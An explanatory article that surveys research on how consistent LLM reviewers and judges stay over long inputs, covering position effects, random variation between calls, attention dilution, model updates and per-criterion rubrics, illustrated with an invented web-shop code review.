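# How consistent LLM reviewers stay over long reviews, and what fixed rubrics change

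## What counts as drift in an LLM reviewer?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An LLM reviewer, or LLM judge, is an LLM that is asked to find faults in a piece of work, score it, or pick the better of two versions. Software teams use LLM reviewers to check code, websites use them to moderate posts, and education companies use them to mark essays. Researchers use them to grade the output of other language models, since a model is cheaper and faster than a panel of people.

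Drift is a systematic change in what a reviewer finds, or in how it scores, that comes from length, position, history or time while the item being judged stays the same. Specialists in educational measurement already used the term for human examiners whose standards shift between occasions. It matters for LLM reviewers because their work is often long. A reviewer may go through forty files of code, several rounds of revision, or thousands of essays over a school year, and the last item should get the same treatment as the first.

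### Rubrics, contexts and a running example

A criterion, or check, is one requirement that the reviewer must test. A rubric is a written set of criteria with rules for scoring them. For example, Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, gave two small models a rubric with five criteria, including correctness and clarity, and guidance for five score bands between 0 and 100. A checklist is a rubric made of separate questions, usually answered yes or no. In *KWBench* (2026), a test of how well models spot problems in office work, each task has a checklist of 15 pass/fail criteria, and the judge gets one criterion per call, without the other 14. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) calls this per-criterion judging and distinguishes it from whole-rubric judging, in which the judge gets the whole rubric at once and is asked for a verdict on every criterion.

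The context is all the text available to the model when it writes a verdict: the instructions, the work under review, and whatever the model has already written. A fresh context comes from a new call and contains only the instructions and the item to be judged.

Suppose a developer proposes a large change, called a pull request, to the code of a web shop. The list of changed lines, called a diff, covers forty files. The team gives the whole diff to an LLM reviewer, together with twelve checks, and asks for comments file by file. Check 3, a security rule, forbids database queries that mix a customer's input into the command itself. The reviewer reports violations of check 3 in five of the first twenty files. It reports none in the last twenty, although a colleague later finds four there. Its comments on the other eleven checks continue as before.

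An LLM reviewer can drop a check partway through a review because the model keeps no separate list of checks, unless someone builds one around it. It writes its comment on file 21 one token at a time, using the whole context to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picking one and appending it. Check 3 can affect that comment only through its text, which is far back in the context by then. How much influence that text has depends on attention, the part of the model that weighs earlier tokens against each other.

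The context also includes the reviewer's own comments on files 1 to 20. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) asked GPT-4 to score news summaries on four qualities in one output, starting with coherence and then consistency with the article. The model's scores for these two qualities had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. GPT-4 is an old model, but its successors also write each score with the earlier ones in context.

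### Five different things called drift

The silence on check 3 has several possible explanations, and people use the word drift for all of them.

Drift may come from the length of the input. The checks are at the top, and by file 40, tens of thousands of tokens later, they may have less effect on what the model writes. An experimenter can test this by placing the same faulty file in a short review and in a long one. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) tested eight models on real pull requests with increasing amounts of information around the diff. All eight did worse as the information grew, which Kumar attributes to "attention dilution". But the prompts grew only from about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, which is too small an increase to show much about long reviews, and the kind of text added may have mattered more than the amount.

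Reviews also come back. The developer repairs some faults, uploads a new version, and the reviewer has to keep track of what remains open. If the reviewer flagged a query in file 5 in the first round, the developer left it alone, and the third round's review omits it, then check 3 may still be working perfectly well on new code. What has gone missing is an open issue. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, built a benchmark of 2,269 such multi-round reviews, called MCR-Bench. Every defect in it carries a state for each round:

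- New, when a reviewer raises it for the first time
- Open, as long as it remains unresolved
- Resolved, once a code change has dealt with it
- Reopened, if it returns after a repair.

The models did worse in later rounds. They dropped defects and mixed up old, repaired and new ones. "Forgetting" describes only some of these errors, because a reviewer that still complains about a repaired query has held on to earlier material for too long.

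Earlier verdicts can also influence later ones. By file 21 the context holds fifteen passes on check 3, which may make a sixteenth more likely. Psychologists call this effect of earlier scores on later ones anchoring. In a related effect, halo, one overall impression affects scores that should be separate, as when neat code earns a pass on security because it is neat. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked twelve models yes/no questions, either in a clean conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions answered mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The history shifted the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and five earlier questions had as much effect as fifty. Cutting reviews from fifty items to five would therefore not reduce this effect, but using a fresh context for each item removes it.

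A check can also fall out because the list is long. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) measured this by having GPT-4o mini swap words in a meaningless text according to a list of rules. The model could follow about 37 or 38 rules before its share of correct swaps fell below 95%. This result does not justify giving a reviewer 37 checks, because swapping a word is far easier than tracing customer input through a program. Kutomanov also cites IFScale, an earlier benchmark of up to 500 simultaneous instructions, where most errors at high load were omissions. Both used writing tasks. *RubricEval* (2026) tested judges and found their verdicts less accurate when the model went through a whole checklist in one pass than when it took one criterion per call, probably because it missed items. In the web shop review, though, the list had twelve checks from the first file to the last, so omission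 by itself cannot explain why check 3 worked for twenty files and then stopped.

Finally, the reviewer may change over weeks, because most teams rent their model from a provider that can replace it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve LLM judges score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. In all five comparisons between an older and a newer model, the average score moved by more than chance would explain. The largest shift was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the newer model scoring the same essays 133 points lower on average.

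Rubrics also change, sometimes on purpose. In the production system described in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), people label about 300 new items every week, and engineers revise the judge's rubric when its scores diverge from those labels. Scores from before and after a revision don't mean the same thing, even if the revision improved the rubric.

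A falling average on a dashboard can mean either that the product got worse or that the judge got stricter, as Li (2026) points out in *Who Drifted*. Li's solution is a reference set, a fixed collection of items with human scores that the judge scores again at intervals. The items don't change, so a lasting shift in the scores the judge gives them must come from the judge.

### Random variation

Random variation means that repeated calls with identical input give different answers, with no consistent direction to the differences. Some of it deliberately comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how often the system picks a token other than the most probable one. Even at temperature zero, where the system always picks the most probable token, repeated calls often give different answers.

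In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He explains why the same request can produce different results. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it returns 0.1. A server handles requests from many customers in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at different times, which is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher.

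He sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After a split like this, the texts can diverge further. With software that keeps the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 responses were identical, but a speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. Users of a rented model cannot normally install such software themselves. Differences can also grow in long exchanges, as *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) showed in experiments where small differences compounded over tokens and turns.

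The usual measure for reviewers is the flip rate, the share of items whose decision changes between two conditions, which may be two identical calls. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared 50 pairs of answers ten times each at temperature 0, with an average flip rate of 6.4%. All the flips came from ten pairs, on which two runs contradicted each other about a third of the time. The inconsistency comes from close calls, which fits the finding in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) that numerical differences between runs hardly matter for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but matter a good deal for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

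So a single missed query in file 30 proves little. The reviewer might have caught it on the next call.

### Noise without drift, drift without noise

In this invented example, three reviewers score one file that human experts rate 7 out of 10. Each reviewer scores it five times at the start of a long review and five times at the end.

| Reviewer | Scores at the start | Mean | Scores at the end | Mean |
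|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 9, 7, 6, 8 | 7 | 8, 6, 9, 5, 7 | 7 |
| B | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 |
| C | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 |

Reviewer A's scores are noisy but do not drift, while B's drift downward without noise. With only one call at the start and one at the end, A might have scored 9 and then 5, a drop twice as large as B's real one. A test for drift therefore needs repeated calls. Averaging several calls reduces A's noise, but it does not correct B's drift or the bias of C, which always scores two points too high.

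Real judges show the same separation. When Sunkavalli lowered the temperature from 0.7 to zero, between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats disappeared, depending on the judge, but how harshly each judge scored on average moved by no more than 9 points in 1,000. Tiwari's two models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, resemble Reviewer C. They gave the same score on all three attempts for 97.3% and 92.3% of the answers, yet their scores correlated with those of human raters at only 0.275 and 0.340, and LLaMA scored 23 points too high on average. Both models are small, and stronger ones may well agree better with people, but measuring repeatability alone would not show whether they do.

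### Recall, precision and agreement

Recall is the share of the real faults that the reviewer reports. Precision is the share of its reports that are real faults. Suppose the web shop's pull request contains 40 faults, and the reviewer makes 30 reports, of which 24 are correct. Its recall is 60% and its precision 80%. If it had also caught the four late violations of check 3, recall would have been 70% and precision 82%. Missing them lowers precision by only about two points and overall recall by ten, but recall on check 3 falls from five out of five in the first half to zero out of four in the second.

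Someone has to decide what the real faults are. Given only the diff and a short summary, the eight models Kumar tested found between 15% and 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised on the same pull requests. These figures measure recall against the issues people wrote down, and human reviewers miss faults too.

Studies of scoring measure how closely the model's verdicts match those of human judges on the same items. Some count exact matches. Others, such as *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), add Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance; that paper uses it to compare a judge's answers across repeated runs. Correlation, the most common measure, shows whether the judge and the humans rank the essays alike but ignores a constant gap between their scores. Sunkavalli's twelve judges all had correlations with the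 human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, although the most lenient and the most severe were 219 points apart on the same essays. If Reviewer B took two points off every file in the second half of a review, its correlation with the human scores for those files would not change.

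## Do LLM reviewers miss more in long inputs?

Models from 2023 to 2025 missed more in long inputs, mostly in the second half. Results for 2026 models are mixed, and the steadiest, GPT-5.6, shows no clear decline up to 32,000 tokens.

The effect of length is hard to isolate because three things can change when a diff grows. The reviewer has more text to read, a given fault may be further from the start or the end, and the new text may be distracting, for example if it contains database queries that look dangerous but are safe. An experimenter can separate these factors by moving one fault through a text of constant length, adding neutral filler around it, or changing what the filler contains. Tests built from realistic work usually change at least two of these factors at once.

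### More text or different text

Kumar's SWE-PRBench closely resembles ordinary code review. It contains 350 merged pull requests from 65 open-source projects, and the faults to find are those that human reviewers raised at the time. Kumar tested the eight models on 100 of the pull requests, using three versions of the prompt. The first contained the diff and a short summary of it, the second added code from around the changes, and the third also added an outline of the project's tests.

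All eight models' scores declined. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, fell from 0.190 on the first version to 0.135 on the second and 0.122 on the third, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mistral Large 3 and Mistral Small both recovered a little between the second version and the third, although Kumar calls the decline monotonic.

The prompts differ by only about 500 tokens, and the scores for different types of fault also suggest that the kind of text mattered more than the amount. When the surrounding code was added, Sonnet's score for faults visible in the changed lines went from 0.18 to 0.19. Its score for faults that can only be understood with the surrounding code fell from 0.22 to 0.10, though the added code should have helped there. If the model had simply paid less attention to everything, both scores should have fallen. Kumar suspects that the models could no longer tell changed lines from unchanged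 ones.

The models may not have missed more with longer inputs. Recall never exceeded 31% with any version of the prompt, but the figures that decline are composite scores. Recall has the largest weight, and Kumar also subtracts points for invented faults and repetition. A model's score can therefore drop from 0.190 to 0.122 even if it finds as many real faults as before. The prompt also asked for four to six issues per pull request, which limits recall wherever people had raised more.

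The work is a March 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher, Kumar. A second judge model rescored the comments on ten of the pull requests and ranked the three versions the same way, which is some reassurance. The finer breakdowns need more caution, because Kumar gives the share of pull requests with directly visible faults as 34% in one place and 66% in another.

Most tests of LLM judges use much shorter texts than a forty-file diff. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, list seven well-known benchmarks in which the average text to be judged has between 94 and 446 tokens. In their own, LongJudgeBench, the average is about 9,250. It covers five kinds of work: research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, long chains of reasoning, and systematic reviews of medical studies. Accuracy means the share of the judge's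 decisions that match those of human experts. Here are two of the models, each judging without a rubric or a reference answer:

| Material | Average tokens | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of reasoning | 3,053 | 62% | 71% |
| Creative writing | 3,509 | 59% | 53% |
| Systematic reviews | 4,764 | 51% | 41% |
| Research reports, new set | 10,131 | 51% | 36% |
| Research reports, older set | 18,013 | 60% | 47% |
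| Surveys, judged on structure | 28,758 | 69% | 42% |
| Surveys, judged on content | 28,758 | 75% | 33% |

LongJudgeBench shows that LLM judges are often wrong about long documents, but it can't show that length is the reason, because its comparisons don't hold the document fixed while changing its length. The tasks also change with length. For the chains of reasoning, the judge decides whether a final answer is correct, while for the surveys it ranks several documents on the same topic. The pattern also differs between models in these tests, with GPT-5.2's accuracy falling with length and GLM-5.1 doing best on the longest documents.

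The benchmark shows that extra text can improve a judge's accuracy. When Chen and colleagues added reference information to the chains of reasoning, GLM-5.1's accuracy rose from 62% to 82% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 60% to 89%, because the addition contained information the judges needed. On the structure of surveys, however, reference material lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 42% to 31%.

### Newer judges and longer inputs

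*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) covers the newest models in this line of work. It mainly studies decision models, which return a probability for each possible answer without writing any text, and compares them with ordinary LLMs such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5. One of its tests uses LongRewardBench, a benchmark introduced in *LongRM* (2025). Each item has a long text, a question, and several answers, which the judge must pick from or rank. The long part is therefore the source material, not the work under review, as when a reviewer checks a short summary against a long report.

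Subramanian sorted pairs of answers by the length of the source, from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The smallest judge in the table, Kev-4B, is a decision model with four billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Its input limit is 65,536 tokens, so the table covers only the 216 pairs that fit. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Judge | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | All |
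|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 59 | 59 | 48 | 41 | 9 | 216 |
| GPT-5.6 | 83.1% | 84.7% | 72.9% | 80.5% | 88.9% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 84.7% | 84.7% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 77.8% | 81.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 79.7% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 73.2% | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9% | 76.3% | 75.0% | 58.5% | 55.6% | 70.8% |
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 78.0% | 66.1% | 66.7% | 61.0% | 77.8% | 69.0% |
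| Kev-4B (decision model) | 78.0% | 59.3% | 56.2% | 56.1% | 44.4% | 62.5% |

GPT-5.6's accuracy stays near 81%, apart from a dip at 16,000 tokens. Kev-4B's accuracy falls from 78.0% to 44.4%, but the last figure is four right answers out of nine, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 79%. Its drop from 46 of 59 pairs correct at 4,000 tokens to 35 of 59 at 8,000 is better evidence, because chance would rarely produce a difference that large if the two groups of pairs were equally difficult.

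The pairs may not have been equally difficult at every length, because each length has its own pairs. Opus 5.5 and both versions of GPT-5.6 scored lowest at 16,000 tokens and did better at 32,000, which suggests that the 16,000-token group happened to contain harder questions. The test varied content along with length, and it did not vary position.

Accuracy on short inputs is a poor guide to accuracy on long ones. On JudgeBench, whose answers average 446 tokens, Opus 5.5 with reasoning scored 94.7% and GPT-5.6 with reasoning scored 93.1%. On the longer inputs in LongRewardBench, Opus was almost ten points behind. All of these figures come from a single run, and on LongRewardBench both models were given each pair in only one order.

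Two other decision models in the study accept at most 32,000 tokens. Their accuracy at 64,000 tokens was 0% because the service rejected the inputs and Subramanian counted every rejection as a wrong answer. These rejections are easy to notice and unrelated to drift, but they can look like a steep decline in accuracy in a table of averages.

### One vulnerability, moved through a file

In *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025) tested whether a fault's position matters by moving the same fault around. They used three vulnerabilities: SQL injection, which the web shop's check 3 should prevent; cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets a web page to run the attacker's own code; and path traversal, where a manipulated file name opens files that should be out of reach. The six models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and two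 Mixtral models, all now old.

The researchers began with 794 real files that each contained a known vulnerability. The models found fewer vulnerabilities in larger files, and fewer when the vulnerability was further from the start. File size and position are linked in real files, since only a large file has room for a vulnerability far from the start. To separate the two effects, the researchers took five vulnerabilities of each type, put each in a block of about 500 characters, and moved the block in steps of 500 through files of 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 25,000 characters. Other code from the same file or project filled the remaining space. This produced 106 versions of every vulnerability, and each model reviewed every version five times. A detection counted only if the model named a line that the real repair had changed.

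The models were less likely to detect vulnerabilities in larger files or deeper within a file, and depth had the stronger effect. In the largest files, they found vulnerabilities near the beginning but tended to miss those near the end, which the researchers call the "lost-in-the-end" effect. This effect varied in strength by model and type of vulnerability.

When the models named the wrong line in files of 16,000 and 25,000 characters, that line was usually within the first 6,000 characters, even though the vulnerability was equally likely to be anywhere in the file. In the smaller files, the wrong answers were spread roughly evenly. Perhaps the models settled on a suspicious but harmless line near the top and did not look much further. If so, they failed because their search was incomplete, not because they lost track of something they had already read.

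This experiment is the most direct evidence that a reviewer can miss a fault because of where it is. Each call asked about a single type of vulnerability, and the model had written no earlier comments, so neither a long checklist nor the model's own output can explain the misses. But the experiment used 15 vulnerabilities, and even the largest files had to fit into Llama 3's context window of about 8,000 tokens. Current models accept inputs many times longer.

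Sovrano and colleagues also cut the 794 real files into pieces and gave the model each piece separately. With the best of four piece sizes for each model and vulnerability type, recall rose by 37% on average. GPT-4's recall for SQL injection rose from 47% to 63%. The shorter input probably accounts for only part of this gain. A file cut into twenty pieces gives the model twenty chances to name the right line, and picking the best piece size afterwards inflates the result. False alarms also increased, because most of the pieces contained nothing wrong.

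### Copying code and understanding it

The loss at the end of the file contradicted the best-known finding about long inputs. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues reported that models use information at the beginning and end of a long input better than information in the middle. Many later tests hide one fact, the "needle", in a "haystack" of filler and ask the model to retrieve it. But reviewers have to do more than retrieve facts. To catch an SQL injection, the model has to find the query and work out what happens when a customer types something malicious.

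Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested these two abilities separately in *Sense and Sensitivity*. They hid a short Python function among 20, 40, 60 or 80 unrelated functions, which made inputs of about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. They also placed the function at eleven positions, varied independently of input length. In one task the model had to copy the function word for word, and in another it had to predict what the function would return for a given input.

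The six larger models copied the function with over 95% accuracy from every position, but their accuracy in predicting its output depended on where it was. On a standard set of 800 functions, prediction accuracy fell as the function moved inward and was lowest when it was 60% to 80% of the way through the input. Compared with each model's best position, the loss ranged from 16% to 84%, with a median of 53%.

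Even this understates the problem, because a model can often guess what familiar code does. If it recognises a sorting routine, it can return a sorted list without following each line. To measure how often models guess, the researchers deleted lines from the functions. With half the lines gone, the models' accuracy at predicting outputs fell by only 60%, although running the code in Python almost never produced the right output once more than a fifth of the lines were missing.

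So they wrote new functions with nothing in them for a model to recognise. Each one adds or subtracts arbitrary numbers of up to two digits and returns the results as a list. Given 81, for example, one function returns 38, 169, 16 and 7. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B got 85% of these right when given the function alone. With 80 other functions around it, accuracy fell by 53 percentage points between the best position and the worst, a relative loss of 91%. These two figures imply accuracy of about 58% in the best position and 5% in the worst, so the extra text lowered accuracy by about 27 points even in the best position.

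The strongest of the ten models, GPT-4.1, was nearly perfect on these functions at every position. When the researchers switched to four-digit numbers, its accuracy fell by up to 31 points in the middle of the input. They conclude that GPT-4.1 had memorised two-digit arithmetic. Another possible explanation is that position matters only when a task is hard enough for the model to sometimes fail. If that holds for reviewing, a strong model will catch an obvious injection anywhere in a diff, but whether it catches a subtle one will depend on where it is.

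Some teams ask their reviewer to quote the lines it has checked. An accurate quotation from file 30 shows that the model can copy the line, which these models could do from anywhere in the input, but it doesn't show that the model understood what the line does.

None of the tasks was a review, and real projects contain many related functions, which might confuse a model more than unrelated ones. Štorek and colleagues presented the study at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026, but GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025.

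### Beginning, middle or end

In both experiments that moved code around, models did well on code near the beginning and worst on code somewhere in the second half. The models that looked for vulnerabilities did best at the beginning and worst at the end, while those that predicted outputs did worst around the third quarter and recovered towards the end. Neither pattern suggests that models simply favour recent material, since they would then do best on whatever comes last.

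The studies may disagree about the end of the input because their tasks differ. A question about a function's output identifies the code to examine, and Štorek and colleagues put the question both before and after the code, so the last functions were right beside it. A reviewer has to search the whole input without such a pointer, and if it stops early, it misses faults near the end. For reviewing, the better-supported pattern is that models find more faults near the beginning, at least for models from 2023 and 2024. "Lost in the middle" describes questions about a known piece of text better than searches for unknown faults. It is unclear whether the 2026 models still show either pattern, because the LongRewardBench results are not broken down by position.

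Tests that plant errors in different parts of a document don't always reveal an effect of position. *ProReviewer* (2026) compared several automatic review systems on 115 scientific papers, each with one deliberate error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. One system, AI-Scientist-v2, caught 27% of the altered conclusions and only 9% of the altered findings. The best system's rates were nearly equal, at 27% and 24%. The gap for AI-Scientist-v2 could reflect a preference for recent material, since conclusions usually come late in a paper, or altered conclusions may be easier to spot wherever they appear.

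Some faults involve more than one part of the input. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) plants errors in financial documents, some longer than 32,000 words. It creates some of the errors by joining passages that were originally far apart, such as the first and last paragraphs. In the web shop, a customer's input might enter the program in file 2 and reach the database in file 35. A reviewer can read both files carefully and still miss the injection if it doesn't connect them.

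Transcripts of AI agents raise the same difficulty. Subramanian gave the judges 292 from agents working on websites and asked, among other things, whether the agent had got stuck in a loop or caused unintended side effects. The ordinary LLMs' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 84% to 90% for loops but only 27% to 34% for side effects. This may be because a loop spans many steps, while a side effect can happen in one. However, only 19 transcripts contained side effects, and the test didn't vary the length of the transcripts or the position of the problems. A proper test would put the same harmful step early in some transcripts and late in others.

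The web shop's reviewer also missed faults late in its input, but the position of the code does not fully explain this. If the model had trouble with files 21 to 40 in general, it should have missed faults there under all twelve checks, not just violations of check 3. Check 3 itself seems to have lost its influence, even though its text is at the very beginning of the context, where models performed best in the code experiments.

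## Why might earlier material lose influence?

Check 3 may lose influence during the review because attention divides a fixed total among more tokens as the context grows. This could plausibly explain why a reviewer drops a check, but nobody appears to have shown that it does.

### How attention divides its weight

An LLM passes its text through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads. For every token, a head computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. When the model is writing its comment on file 21, the head multiplies the latest token's query by each earlier token's key to get a score for how well the two match.

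A function called softmax turns the scores into weights. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the weights add up to 1. The head then multiplies each token's value by its weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum on.

Suppose one token in check 3 scores 8 points higher than n other tokens, which all have the same score. Its weight is e⁸/(e⁸ + n), and e⁸ is about 2,981. The table gives this weight for three values of n, along with two variations.

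| Other tokens (n) | Lead of 8 | Lead of 13 | Lead of 8 at first, growing with log n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

If a token's attention score leads the others by a fixed 8, it loses nearly all its weight as the number of other tokens grows. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that to keep half the weight, the token needs a lead of about ln n, where n is the number of other tokens. That lead is 6.9 for 1,000 other tokens and 11.5 for 100,000.

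The column for a lead of 13 may help explain why only check 3 faded in the web shop review. The other eleven checks are right beside it, equally far from file 40, and they kept working. Length alone can't explain that difference, but length combined with unequal leads could. A check with a lead of 8 and one with a lead of 13 would each have most of the weight early in the review, but only the check with a lead of 8 would fade.

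Some real models counter this dilution by multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the context length. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical justification for this method, which the Qwen models use. In the last column of the table, the method more than offsets the extra tokens. However, *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that different heads need different amounts of sharpening, so the method may not suit every head.

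The other tokens don't all have equal scores either. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the sharpening a head needs depends on how many tokens score close to the top. In the example, one other token with the same high score gets as much weight as 2,981 neutral tokens. A long stretch of unrelated code might therefore weaken check 3's influence less than a few passages that resemble the check, such as harmless database queries or the reviewer's own earlier comments on it.

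A low weight in one head also doesn't mean the information is lost. Other heads may give the check more weight, and earlier layers may already have copied its content into tokens closer to file 21.

### Why the beginning and the end have an advantage

LLMs that write from left to right use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token is therefore available to every token, and each later one is available to fewer, until the last is available only to itself.

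Stacking layers strengthens this advantage. If three tokens have equal attention scores, the third token draws a third of its content from each of the three in the first layer. It does the same in the second layer, but by then half of the second token's content comes from the first token. Directly and indirectly, the first token supplies 61% of the third token's content after two layers and 79% after three.

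*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a simplified network with one attention head per layer, the first token's share of influence approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text is about.

Position encodings, which mark each token's position, can instead favour nearby tokens. The decay mask does this by subtracting a fixed amount from an attention score for every token of distance. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. Under the conditions Wu and colleagues analysed, it also favours nearby tokens, though less strongly than the decay mask.

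Nearby tokens have an advantage within a single layer, but early tokens gain influence over many layers. For the decay mask, Wu and colleagues calculate that the most influential token is about t/(eᵐ − 1) positions back, where t is the number of layers. If m is 0.1, that token is about 114 positions back with 12 layers and 228 with 24.

They also trained small networks to find the matching item in a list of eight. When the match was equally likely to be in any position during training, deeper networks favoured the beginning more than shallower ones. When the match was always first or last in training, networks with position encodings did well at both ends and worst in the middle. The university's announcement, *Unpacking the bias of large language models*, credits the researchers with discovering the mechanism behind position bias, which is too strong a claim for a proof about simplified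 networks and experiments with eight items.

Training data can produce the same U-shaped pattern in full language models. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a second paper called *Lost in the Middle*, trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. Models trained to recall the whole list tended to start from the beginning. Models trained to recall only the last one to seven words did better on words nearer the end. When the researchers combined the two tasks, both GPT-2 models remembered the ends of the list better than the middle. Llama recalled almost everything but started from either end.

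Models' better recall of the beginning of a text seems to depend partly on attention sinks, initial tokens that attract a large share of attention despite carrying little meaning. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the layers with strong sinks, models got worse at recalling whole lists, especially the first word, but their recall of the last few words barely changed.

The first part of this theory fits the finding that older models detect more vulnerabilities near the start of a file. Its prediction for check 3 is less clear. The check is near the beginning, which should help, but the effect is strongest for the very first tokens, and the check gets further from the reviewer's current position with every file.

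### Does length do harm by itself?

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Du, Tian and colleagues tested whether a model can fail at a long task even when it can find everything it needs. They split short problems into evidence and a question, then added padding. The problems came from three standard benchmarks, one each for school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge and coding, and from a new task in which the model had to add up three of 50 listed variables.

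The padding was either essays by the investor Paul Graham, blank spaces, or tokens hidden from the model by a mask. In the masked condition, the model could attend only to the evidence and question, but their positions were as far apart as if the padding were visible. The researchers also tried putting the spaces before the evidence, so that the question came directly after it. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with 30,000 tokens of padding:

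| Condition | Adding variables | School maths | Multiple choice | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without padding | 96–97% | 86–88% | 63% | 57% |
| Essays in between | −85 points | −12 | −24 | −48 |
| Spaces in between | −48 | −7 | −20 | −32 |
| Spaces before the evidence | −20 | −7 | −19 | −18 |
| Masked tokens in between | −50 | −20 | −21 | −50 |

The researchers measured retrieval in a separate test by asking the model to copy out the evidence and question exactly. On the multiple-choice problems, Llama did this 97% of the time both without padding and with 30,000 tokens of essays, but its answer accuracy fell by 24 points with the essays. "Perfect retrieval" is a less accurate description of the results for the variables, where exact copying fell from 100% to 83%.

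The separate test also leaves a gap in the argument, because a model that copies the evidence when told to may not use it the same way when told only to answer.

Three stronger models of the time, tested with spaces, mostly lost less accuracy. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added the variables perfectly at every length, and Gemini's accuracy in school mathematics rose by six points at 30,000 tokens. But Claude's multiple-choice accuracy fell from 82% to about 15%. That is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so Claude may have stopped answering in the required form. The published Claude figures may also be unreliable, because the rows for variables and coding are identical, probably through a copying error. Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

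A newer study, *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), casts doubt on whether masking and spaces isolate the effect of length. It reproduces the loss from masked padding, but in a retrieval task with 32,000 tokens, masking neutral text lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same text visible did not lower it. Masking leaves thousands of empty positions between the evidence and the question, a gap that models never encounter in training.

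Padding with spaces may be just as unnatural. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, answered 59.1% of multiple-choice questions correctly without padding. At 4,096 tokens, its accuracy was 57.5% with neutral text and 36.0% with spaces. The study didn't compare spaces with neutral text on these questions at greater lengths, so it doesn't show that length is harmless, but it weakens the claim that Du and colleagues had removed every cause other than length.

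Tests of newer models have produced mixed results on whether longer contexts reduce accuracy. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested models on visual puzzles after adding thousands of unrelated ones to the context. As the context grew from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens, GPT-5.5's accuracy went from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%. Neither change was statistically significant over ten runs, but the comparison started at 99,000 tokens, so it would miss any loss before that point. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on contexts from 8,000 to a million tokens, and most scores fell steadily up to 128,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 then lost 12 points between 128,000 and 256,000, while models that reason before answering generally lost a smaller share of their scores.

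Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant evidence, then answers in a second call that contains only that copy and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the original input, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy in school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most about four points on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a benchmark for long inputs.

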